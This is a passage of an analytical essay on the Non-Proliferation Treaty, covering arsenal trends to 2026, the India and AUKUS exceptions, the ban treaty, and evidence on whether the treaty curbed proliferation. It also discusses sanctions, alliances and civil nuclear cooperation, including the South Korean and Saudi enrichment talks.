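The incumbents' best defence is that the number of warheads has fallen by about 83%, with nearly all of the reduction in the American and Russian arsenals. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2026 it had an estimated 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

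The total now makes their record look better than it is, because it includes about 2,400 warheads that are no longer in military stockpiles, most of them retired and awaiting dismantlement. The usable stockpile was 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because dismantlement is slowing while the deployment of new weapons speeds up.

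All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. China has about 620 warheads and had loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields by January 2026. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and stopped publishing its size. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in 2021 and plans to buy twelve American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Replacing an old missile with a new one does not in itself break Article VI, but it is expensive, and a government that planned to disarm soon would have less reason to do it.

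The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. The treaty was already weak, since inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, but its expiry removed the legal ceiling. Both countries have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could, and SIPRI expects increases to come partly from adding warheads to these missiles.

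Kimball reports that at the 2026 review conference Russia and China urged Washington to consider Moscow's offer to respect the old limits for one more year. Yet the five recognised powers together removed any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations from the draft text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that they also removed milder requests for transparency. Kimball judges that none of the five can credibly claim to comply with Article VI. In the 1990s, when the United States and Russia were cutting their warheads by the thousand, the five could reasonably answer that charge, at least if Article VI requires only good-faith effort. By mid-2026 no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits with one another, so the five were failing to meet even that lenient standard.

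### Exceptions for India and Australia

A 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India buy foreign reactors and fuel. The United States pushed for it, and Ireland, Austria and New Zealand were among the last to give way. In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It could still make weapons material in the other eight reactors.

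Critics worried most that importing fuel for its inspected reactors would let India reserve more of its own uranium for weapons. Indian mines were struggling to supply both power stations and the military programme, so even a sale under perfect safeguards could help the arsenal. Defenders replied that India, unlike Pakistan, had not let its nuclear technology leak abroad and that the deal brought more of its plants under inspection. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. The deal reversed the apartheid complaint, because India had refused to renounce the bomb and still gained much of the civil trade that the treaty's members had renounced it to obtain.

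AUKUS, a 2021 agreement among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, raises a subtler problem. Australia, a non-nuclear member of the treaty, plans to buy at least three American nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new class with Britain. The submarines' reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty text published by UNODA requires safeguards only on peaceful activities, and Australia would be the first non-nuclear member to use this exemption for submarine fuel.

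Australia, Britain and the United States say the reactors for Australia's submarines will arrive sealed, that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel, and that they will agree special arrangements with the IAEA. China calls the plan a proliferation risk. Formally, Australia is claiming no privilege, because every non-nuclear member of the treaty has the same right to withdraw naval fuel from inspection. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine, and Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors. It is very hard to imagine Washington accepting an Iranian request to take weapons-grade uranium out of inspection. Part of that difference in treatment is fair, since Iran concealed enrichment plants and Australia has a clean record. The rest is due to Australia's alliance with the United States, and a newcomer without powerful allies cannot tell how much each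 factor counted.

### A treaty that bans the bomb for everyone

Many non-nuclear states responded to the stalled promise of disarmament by writing a treaty without the nuclear-armed states. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the treaty to the court's 1996 opinion, in which the judges found a duty to negotiate disarmament but no universal ban on nuclear weapons. In 2016 the General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban, and on 7 July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with only the Netherlands voting against.

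The treaty, in force since January 2021, bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, it also requires them to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land. Its rules are the same for every member, so it removes the inequality Singh complained of in the way India had once recommended.

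Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and Kazakhstan have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and each had earlier either campaigned for the cap or given up weapons on its territory. Membership is growing slowly, from 69 parties in November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), to 75 three years later. All nine nuclear-armed states, including India, boycotted the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. India's absence suggests that its objection to the two-tier order weakened somewhat once it had joined the upper tier.

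NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia have also stayed out of the ban treaty. Joining would mean giving up American nuclear protection, because the treaty bars members from encouraging anyone else to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. When the ban was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said it was incompatible with deterrence, which in their view had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for seventy years. Singh said something similar about India. Critics also say the treaty's verification is weak because it does not require members to accept the Additional Protocol. Its supporters say it complements the older treaty, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports.

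The ban has not eliminated any warheads, and it binds only countries that had none. Its effects so far have been for people harmed by nuclear testing. The 2026 conference set up a programme to match affected communities with offers of aid, but put off creating a trust fund. Campaigners credit the treaty with some influence on a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and on a wider French compensation law.

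### Order against justice

The usual reply to the critics is that an unfair order may be better than none. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, wrote the best-known treatment of this problem in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He defined order as a pattern of conduct that protects the basic goals of a society of states, such as keeping the peace and preserving the states themselves. Equal treatment of states is a matter of justice, which can conflict with order. A rule giving every country the same right to nuclear weapons would be fair and might be disastrous. Bull thought order had a certain priority because people need it to achieve almost anything else. But he did not think it should always come first, and he held that changes most states regarded as just could strengthen it. In a 1980 essay, "The Great Irresponsibles?", he doubted that the two superpowers were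 behaving like trustworthy guardians of the system.

Defenders of the cap can also argue that it benefits the countries it restrains. Thomas Graham led the American effort at the 1995 conference, and Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the treaty's extension partly to a belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. In the example of two hostile neighbours, a country benefits from the cap if its rivals are capped too. The cap restrains Mexico's neighbours in Latin America, so Mexico gets 4 for a region without bombs instead of a possible 2 for one where everybody has them, and the inequality mainly lowers its status. India's rival China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states, so India gets 0 if it abstains and 2 if it arms, and accepting the inequality could have left it insecure.

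Even Mexico can object that its payoff of 2 without a treaty is the wrong comparison. Suppose a world in which the five nuclear-weapon states had also disarmed would be worth 5 to Mexico. The cap then leaves Mexico better off than it would be with no treaty but worse off than the treaty promised. Similarly, an employer who withholds part of an agreed wage isn't excused because his staff earn more than the unemployed.

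The defenders' best answer is to dispute the 5. In a disarmed world many countries would still know how to build a bomb, and the first to do so would gain the advantage that worried Aiken. If that danger were bad enough, disarmament might be worth less than 4 to Mexico as well, and the incumbents would be breaking a promise that was better not kept. Nobody has tested whether the danger is that bad, and the incumbents are poor judges of it because they would have to give up their weapons.

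## Would more countries have the bomb without the cap?

The case for accepting an unequal treaty depends on the cap having worked. If the same nine countries would have nuclear weapons today without the treaty, the inspections and the export controls, newcomers have put up with a lower status for nothing. In March 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said at a news conference that he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, according to CSIS.

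A failed forecast is poor evidence for the policy that followed it, because the forecast may have been wrong from the start. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts have persistently overestimated both how fast nuclear weapons would spread and how many countries would get them. He blames much of this on the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. In biology the word describes cells that multiply by dividing, so it suggests that each bomb leads to more bombs and that any country able to build one eventually will. But an alarming forecast can also frighten governments into policies that prevent what it predicted, so the cap may have worked even though Kennedy's forecast was wrong.

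A better starting point is the number of countries that have considered a bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, of which 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The ten are today's nine nuclear powers and South Africa. The highest estimate Pelopidas found is that 39 countries have ever engaged in nuclear weapons activity of any kind, only a fifth of the members of the United Nations.

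By Bleek's count, 21 countries explored getting nuclear weapons but never got them. The treaty may have stopped them, but so may American threats, an ally's protection, incompetence or a change of mind.

### One table, two explanations

Members of the treaty have seldom tried to build nuclear weapons, while countries outside it have tried much more often. This would be strong evidence that the treaty works if governments had joined at random, but they chose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, by the analyst Bressler, describes several possible cases. Some governments had no interest in the bomb and joined gladly. Others wanted one, joined reluctantly under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections and the risk of punishment stood in their way. In some countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it. A government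 that wants a bomb has good reason to pretend that it doesn't, so an outsider can't reliably tell these cases apart.

An example with invented figures shows how misleading the record can be. Imagine 100 countries and a treaty that has no effect on anyone's behaviour. Eighty of the countries have no interest in a bomb, and 76 of them join. The other 20 want one, and only four of them join. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a programme, whether or not they have joined. Two of the 80 members therefore start one, compared with eight of the 20 non-members.

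| | Countries | Start a weapons programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Non-members | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty are 16 times as likely as members to start a nuclear weapons programme, but the same ten programmes would exist without the treaty.

Now suppose that each of the 100 countries would have a 40% chance of starting a programme if there were no treaty. Eighty join for reasons unrelated to weapons, and membership cuts their chance to 2.5%. On average this produces the same table, but without the treaty there would be 40 programmes instead of ten. A researcher who saw only the table could not tell which case produced it.

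The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty. The next best evidence would be a chance event that pushed countries into the treaty regardless of their nuclear plans, but nobody has found a convincing one. CSIS therefore suggests that the question of the treaty's effect may be what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call fundamentally unidentified, meaning that no analysis of the available data can settle it.

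### What the statistical studies found

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compiled the earlier quantitative research on the Nonproliferation Treaty. Of 13 studies that measured the correlation between the treaty and proliferation, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

These 13 tests are not independent, because they rely on largely the same few weapons programmes. Governments ran those programmes in secret, so researchers disagree about when some of them began and ended, or whether they were weapons programmes at all. Even published summaries of Bleek's paper give different counts of launched programmes, with 17 on the Belfer Center's page and 16 on that of its co-publisher, the James Martin Center. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two can change a study's result.

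Many studies also record membership as a yes or no, which hides large differences in what membership involved. According to Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, the average delay in bringing a safeguards agreement into force has been nearly ten years, against the 18 months the treaty allows. Only 55% of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995, rising to 87% by 2010. If the treaty works mainly through inspection, a study that counts uninspected members as fully bound will understate how effective inspection is.

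Membership can also result from some other pressure. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was working to stop Seoul's weapons programme. In a statistical model that includes only treaty membership, restraint that came largely from the alliance would look like an effect of the treaty.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for self-selection, using data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances and an indirect measure of its preferences. They then paired members with non-members that were very similar on these measures. Non-members had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

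CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but matching removes only the differences that the researchers can measure. In the invented world where the treaty does nothing, suppose an indicator correctly identifies a country's interest in the bomb three times out of four. Among the countries it marks as interested, about 7% of members start a programme, against 46% of non-members. The gap has shrunk from sixteenfold to nearly sevenfold, but the treaty causes none of what remains.

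Real governments probably sorted themselves into members and nonmembers less neatly than the invented ones did, which is a reason to trust Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate more than the example implies. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all joined the treaty after at least exploring a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that an unmeasured difference between members and nonmembers would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A smaller one could still put the treaty's true effect well below the sixfold difference they report.

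The comparison of members with non-members could also miss part of the treaty's benefit, since inspections in one country reassure its neighbours, even those outside the treaty. Some of the non-members in the data may have felt safer because the treaty already existed. The members' willingness to comply may also have depended on the cap, as in Coe and Vaynman's collusion model. We would therefore expect to see willing compliance whether the cap mattered a great deal or not at all.

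The data also come from a period, 1970 to 2000, when the world had either two superpowers that agreed about nonproliferation or one that cared a good deal about it. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's prospects, argues that the treaty may have succeeded because of those conditions. The estimates can't show how it would have done without a great power supporting it.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

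Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have mostly succeeded by deterring countries from starting a weapons programme. Sanctions look like a failure if one counts only the countries that gave up a bomb because of them, and Pakistan and North Korea built theirs anyway.

Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s with laws that cut off most American aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside the permitted arrangements. Miller argues that a rational leader would then consider the likely sanctions before starting work on a bomb. Only governments with little to lose would go ahead, while those that depended heavily on the United States would not start, so the programmes that sanctions have failed to stop belong to the first group. He thinks the threat partly explains why countries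 began pursuing nuclear weapons less often.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 governments are tempted to seek a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade, aid or protection, and the threat of sanctions deters them all. The other five are isolated enough to proceed. The United States sanctions them, and one gives up. An observer who studies only the sanctions that were imposed finds a success rate of one in five, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

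This argument needs testing, because a similar story could excuse almost any policy with a poor record. Miller's version at least makes a prediction about timing. If dependence on the United States restrained governments only because they feared sanctions, it should have restrained them much more after the laws of the late 1970s than before. South Korea and Taiwan fit this prediction, since both began secret weapons work before Congress acted.

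The success of American policy against nuclear programmes already under way seems to depend on how much the target has to lose. Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* examines American policy towards Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. Only Taiwan relied on the United States for its survival, and it is the only clear American success of the four. Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable generally considered the book a strong contribution, especially on sanctions.

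A government already under sanctions for its weapons programme will stop only if it expects the sanctions to end. A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that the United States can no longer promise that convincingly. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war, but severe sanctions stayed in place and the United States overthrew its government in 2003. A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, until Washington, which had repeatedly been late in meeting its own commitments, abandoned the deal over a secret North Korean enrichment programme. Unreliable relief makes it harder to persuade Iran to give up a programme, but it may make a newcomer even warier of starting one, since sanctions might remain even if it stopped.

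Sanctions may also help to explain why civil nuclear power has not led more countries to the bomb. Miller finds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek weapons, partly because they have more to lose from sanctions.

### Governments that did not want the bomb

Etel Solingen attributes nuclear restraint largely to economic strategy. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), she compares East Asia with the Middle East and argues that leaders who stake their political survival on exports, foreign investment and growth have reason to avoid a bomb, because it would alarm investors and trading partners. Leaders who rely on state industries, military spending and hostility to the outside world have much less to lose by pursuing one. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan largely fit the first description by the end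 of the Cold War, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea fit the second. If she is right, the treaty deserves little credit, since the outward-looking countries would have abstained anyway.

Solingen's and Miller's theories are hard to tell apart in the data because countries that depend on trade also fear sanctions. If nobody threatened sanctions, Miller would expect more trading countries to try for a bomb, while Solingen would expect most to abstain. The early 1970s are a partial test, and they favour Miller, since South Korea and Taiwan were already pursuing export-led growth when they worked on weapons. Solingen's theory still explains well why their leaders backed down when Washington objected.

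Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that most leaders never seriously want the bomb. The exceptions fear a particular enemy and strongly believe that their own nation is that enemy's equal or better. He compares France, India, Australia and Argentina, and finds that leaders' decisions followed their view of the nation more closely than the danger it faced.

Hymans adds in a later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), that most countries are better off without nuclear weapons, because the explosions are so indiscriminate and their effects so lasting that the weapons are useless for nearly all military purposes. He notes that no rush to arm followed India's test in 1974, the revelation of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 or the three North Korean tests by 2013. In 2013 fewer countries were engaged in suspicious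 nuclear activity than ever before.

Egypt, for example, lost interest in the bomb while its position was getting worse. According to Pelopidas, Cairo began military nuclear work in the 1950s, when it was stronger than Israel in conventional forces. By the early 1970s it had lost the 1967 war, it knew more about Israel's bomb, and it probably had no Soviet promise of nuclear protection, yet it gave up its own programme. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of a neighbour's bomb drives a country to build one. It also weakens the view, which Verdier cites, that American diplomacy kept Egypt from arming.

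Technical capability explains even less than fear does. Sweden and Switzerland had advanced technology and did military nuclear work, but never built a bomb. Pelopidas notes that more countries ended their nuclear weapons activity after acquiring a research reactor than before. One would expect the opposite if technical progress led governments towards a bomb.

These explanations are less independent of the cap than their supporters sometimes suggest. Hymans says that governments increasingly see a country that builds a new arsenal as paranoid and power-hungry, when they might once have thought it prudent. A treaty that nearly every country has signed probably helped cause that change. In the 1950s, before the treaty existed, Sweden's politicians could discuss a Swedish bomb as an ordinary question of defence.

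### Programmes that failed on their own

Governments that badly wanted a bomb have often failed to build one. Hymans counts 17 projects that began with a firm political decision to produce the bomb. All seven launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, there would be about a 0.6% probability that all seven early projects succeeded.

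The later projects should have been easier, because much of the science was public by then and more of the equipment was for sale. A lack of money doesn't explain the failures either. Countries that failed had an average income of $5,520 a head when they began, in 1990 dollars, compared with $3,773 for those that built the bomb.

Hymans blames bad management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and engineers who can solve technical problems without interference from politicians. He argues that they had enough independence to do so in the United States, Britain, France and even Stalin's Soviet Union. Later projects were mostly in countries where one powerful leader could overrule experts, reward flatterers and set engineers against each other. Mao ruled China in much the same way, but the general who ran its bomb project protected the experts from politics. China tested a bomb in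 1964, nine years after starting and two years before the Cultural Revolution sent many scientists to work on farms.

Iraq's secret programme had cost about a billion dollars by the time inspectors uncovered it. Hymans argues that Saddam Hussein's distrust and interference wore down an initially enthusiastic staff. CSIS reports that other analysts thought in hindsight that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test in 1991, because it could have used its safeguarded reactor fuel. Hymans replies that the crash effort to use this fuel had also run into technical trouble and made almost no progress.

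Export controls might also explain these failures. Hymans himself says Iraq depended on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, and a country that can't buy openly has to make do with such people. He replies that the controls and inspections were weak until the early 1990s, while projects had been going badly since the 1970s. That is a fair objection to crediting the inspectors with most of the failures.

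Hymans's finding is a weaker objection to crediting the cap as a whole, because his figures measure how well projects did once governments had committed to them, and the cap may have changed which governments committed. If the treaty, alliances and fear of sanctions persuaded countries with capable civil services, such as Sweden, not to try, the remaining projects would be under leaders like Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. The success rate would then fall even if inspectors never found anything. Self-selection, which makes the treaty look too effective in the membership figures, could therefore make it look almost irrelevant in Hymans's.

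### Protection by a nuclear ally

A country can also forgo the bomb because an ally promises to defend it with nuclear weapons. In a 2014 statistical study, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that such guarantees make countries less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Their *Friends Don't Let Friends Proliferate in the Middle East or East Asia* applies the argument to American allies that seem to be leaving the option open as Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programs advance, and draws lessons from South Korea and Britain.

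The United States gives its firmest security guarantees to countries with dangerous neighbours, and those countries have the strongest reasons to want a bomb. South Korea would be more likely than Portugal or New Zealand to build one if none of the three had an ally. A simple comparison of protected and unprotected countries may therefore make guarantees look less useful than they are.

American protection does not explain every country's choice. Pelopidas points out that Britain and France built the bomb despite having it, and that Libya and South Africa gave up their programmes without it. Britain is a doubtful example, because its government decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. France is a better one, because its leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris, and a promise from Washington could not remove that doubt.

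### How many more

Historical cases avoid some of the selection problem, because archives can reveal what a government wanted before it signed. They can also be used to test whether the regime detects countries that try to build a weapon. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a recent paper, takes this approach, observing that scholars mostly judge the treaty by whether new nuclear powers appear. The regime's detection record is mixed. According to CSIS, inspections helped to expose the North Korean and Iranian programmes, but the IAEA largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. No country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections, and North Korea left three years before its first test.

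As a rough guess, about six more countries would have the bomb without the cap, bringing the total to 15, the bottom of Kennedy's range. This assumes that all 21 countries that explored a bomb without getting one would have launched full programmes, and that three in ten would have succeeded, as in Hymans's projects since 1970. The figure could be too low, because Sweden or Switzerland would probably have run a better project than Libya did, and because each new nuclear power might have frightened others into trying. It could also be too high, because some of the 21 dropped the idea for reasons unrelated to the cap, as Egypt may have done.

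Without the cap, a few more countries would probably have the bomb, but 15 or 20 more seems unlikely because many governments showed little sign of wanting one. The evidence is strongest for the combined effect of inspections, alliances and threats, and nobody can say with much confidence how much of that effect is due to the treaty alone. South Korea had the engineers, the money and a hostile neighbour that later built its own bomb, and it is hard to see what besides American pressure would have stopped Park Chung-hee from building one.

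## Did newcomers get the civil technology they were promised?

Suppliers have readily sold reactors to newcomers that could pay for them, and the IAEA has helped poorer countries with medicine and farming, but suppliers have mostly refused to share enrichment and reprocessing technology. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant under American pressure in the 1970s and still needs Washington's consent to reprocess its fuel. It has since built about 26 power reactors and sold four to the United Arab Emirates.

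### Does the right include making fuel?

Whether that refusal breaks the treaty depends on how one reads Article IV. It recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy, but mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Iran, Brazil and many other non-nuclear members take "production" to include making fuel. The United States has long argued that the article includes no right to enrich or reprocess, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2013 Wendy Sherman, a US negotiator with Iran, told a Senate committee that Article IV doesn't mention enrichment.

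American officials had sounded more generous in 1968. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate the treaty as long as it was under safeguards. Foster and Sherman can both be right, because a member may be free to enrich without being entitled to get the machines from anyone else. The freedom to enrich is fairly clear. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which strongly opposes helping Saudi Arabia to enrich, accepts that the kingdom may lawfully do so under IAEA safeguards. It is much harder to find an entitlement to the machines in the treaty. Parties promise only to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange, so a supplier can argue that a sale it considers dangerous isn't possible.

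The freedom to enrich may still be worth little if every company that makes centrifuges refuses to sell them and a country risks sanctions for developing its own. Newcomers have a better legal argument in the treaty's words "without discrimination", since the incumbents have accepted fuel plants in some non-nuclear countries and opposed them in others. At the 2010 review conference, the treaty's members agreed that each country's choices about its fuel cycle should be respected, but this did not settle the dispute. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) identifies peaceful use as one of the issues still dividing the conference in 2026.

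### What newcomers received

At the end of 2025, about one in eight treaty members without nuclear weapons (24 countries) had working power reactors. Most were in Europe and East Asia. South Africa had the only nuclear power station in Africa, and Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had the only ones in Latin America.

Most of the others went without reactors for reasons that have little to do with the cap. A large reactor costs billions of dollars, and engineers usually advise against letting one unit supply more than about a tenth of a grid's power, because the grid may black out when that unit stops. A 1-gigawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of roughly 10 gigawatts, and many African countries have grids smaller than 1 gigawatt. Governments that want a reactor can usually find a seller. Russia's state nuclear company has been building the first nuclear power stations in Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh,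 largely with Russian money.

These sales are also weak evidence that the incumbents were rewarding newcomers' restraint. Neither Pakistan nor India belongs to the treaty, but Pakistan has bought power reactors from China, and India bought two from Russia even before its 2008 exemption.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme comes closer to fulfilling the promise. It provides equipment, training and expert advice to about 150 countries and territories. In the mid-2020s its main fund had a target of roughly €100 million a year, or less than €700,000 per recipient. The fund is smaller than the safeguards budget. Members must pay their share of the cost of inspections but contribute to the fund voluntarily, and developing countries have complained about this difference for decades.

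Much of the programme serves purposes other than electricity, such as farming and water management. To control tsetse flies, which spread a wasting disease in cattle, technicians breed large numbers of males, sterilise them with radiation and release them. Wild females that mate with them have no offspring. This method helped to clear the flies from the main island of Zanzibar in the 1990s. Hydrologists measure isotopes in groundwater to learn how old it is, so that a government can see whether rain is refilling a well or farmers are draining water that will not be replaced. Plant breeders have used radiation to produce thousands of crop varieties.

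Doctors recommend radiotherapy for about half of all cancer patients, but more than twenty African countries had no machine for it when the IAEA launched its Rays of Hope programme in February 2022. The programme helps governments buy machines, train staff and pass safety laws, and it supports larger hospitals that train specialists from neighbouring countries. More than eighty governments have asked to take part, far more than the funding can cover. For many of the poorest members, the treaty's promise of civil technology has brought only a few training courses and, in some cases, a machine in the capital.

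The incumbents also gave up little by offering this help. Most modern radiotherapy machines contain no nuclear material and could not help anyone build a bomb. Countries qualify for the help by joining the IAEA rather than the treaty, so Pakistan, which has never signed the treaty, receives it too.

### The technologies suppliers held back

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. The suppliers' 1978 guidelines were partly a reaction to these contracts. They asked sellers to exercise restraint, to encourage jointly owned plants instead of national ones, and to require any buyer of enrichment technology to keep enrichment below 20% unless the seller agreed otherwise. France abandoned the Pakistani contract the same year.

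The suppliers relied on that general call for restraint for the next three decades, then added specific conditions in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association, a supplier should now authorise enrichment or reprocessing exports only if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, along with an Additional Protocol or, until one is in force, a suitable alternative such as a regional inspection arrangement. The alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through ABACC and have not accepted the protocol. Like the rest of the guidelines, the rule is not legally binding.

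Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act is a stricter tool, requiring a formal agreement before major nuclear trade with any country. The United States has negotiated "123 agreements" with 50 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA, according to Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. A non-nuclear partner must accept permanent safeguards on what it buys and must not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent. If it tests a nuclear device with that material, the United States can demand everything back. The conditions also cover material made with American equipment, including plutonium that forms inside an American-supplied reactor. The president can waive a condition, but both houses of Congress must then approve the agreement.

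The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter limits in its 2009 agreement with the United States, permanently renouncing enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil. American officials began calling this the "gold standard". The four South Korean reactors the Emirates then bought now produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. The agreement also lets the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States gives any other non-nuclear country in the Middle East a more generous deal.

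The United States, by contrast, let Japan reprocess spent fuel. The Carter administration tried to stop Japan's first reprocessing plant in 1977 but gave way, and a 1988 agreement gave Japan advance consent to reprocess fuel subject to American control. Japan has since accumulated about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, which did much of the reprocessing. Japan's own large plant at Rokkasho has been under construction since 1993, and its owner has postponed completion more than two dozen times.

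Timing explains more of the difference between Japan and South Korea than alliance with Washington does, because both are American allies. Japan already had a plant when American policy hardened, while South Korea had only a contract and had also been caught working on a bomb. Germany and the Netherlands similarly kept the enrichment plants they had started with Britain in the 1970s. In effect, the rules on fuel technology have a cut-off like the treaty's 1967 one, although no date is written into them.

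Efforts to turn restraint into a general rule have failed. Scheinman describes years of futile debate in which non-nuclear members would not accept new limits until the nuclear-armed states did more to disarm. He also expected Arab states and Turkey to reject technical inferiority if Iran kept expanding its enrichment.

### South Korea and Saudi Arabia in 2026

Washington has recently loosened its position toward both countries. South Korea's current agreement, from 2015, lets it enrich uranium to below 20% if a high-level joint commission agrees, but the United States opposed using that option until November 2025, when President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung issued a joint statement that promised progress on enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear-powered submarines. Any South Korean plant would have to use South Korean technology.

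Talks opened in June 2026. A second round was due in July but still had no date on 1 October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). By then Seoul had agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and a deputy foreign minister told South Korean lawmakers that investment was "closely linked to security matters". Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reported that at the end of October an American official saw opportunities to cooperate on fuel but also many unresolved issues. The talks had still made no progress by 4 December, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*, and officials hoped a meeting between the two presidents on 14 and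 15 December would restart them.

Saudi Arabia has got further with a much smaller nuclear industry. It has no power reactors, and its one research reactor has no fuel. After more than ten years of talks, it signed a 123 agreement with the United States in July 2026 without renouncing enrichment or accepting the Additional Protocol. The two governments will first spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom makes sense. If both then agree in writing, a Saudi plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, and after a second study to 20%. Trump has said the agreement does not allow enrichment, which is true only in that it doesn't yet authorise any.

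IAEA inspectors would get extra powers only at sites covered by the agreement. The Arms Control Association objects that these powers would do little to find a hidden plant elsewhere, and the failure to find one in Iraq is what led to the protocol. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, considers the provisions satisfactory, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Saudi leaders have said publicly that they would seek a bomb if Iran got one. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* cites an American intelligence assessment from September 2026 that Riyadh had not ruled out seeking one.

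The administration's main defence, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues, is that China or Russia will build the Saudi programme if Americans don't. This is plausible for reactors but less so for enrichment. Neither country has given the Saudis enrichment technology so far, and Russia's nuclear company prefers to sell a reactor with a lifetime supply of fuel, which a customer that made its own fuel wouldn't need.

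The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses of Congress voted against it. A close Senate vote was expected, but Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reported that the House would not vote before the deadline. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia must first establish relations with Israel, a condition that isn't in the text. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

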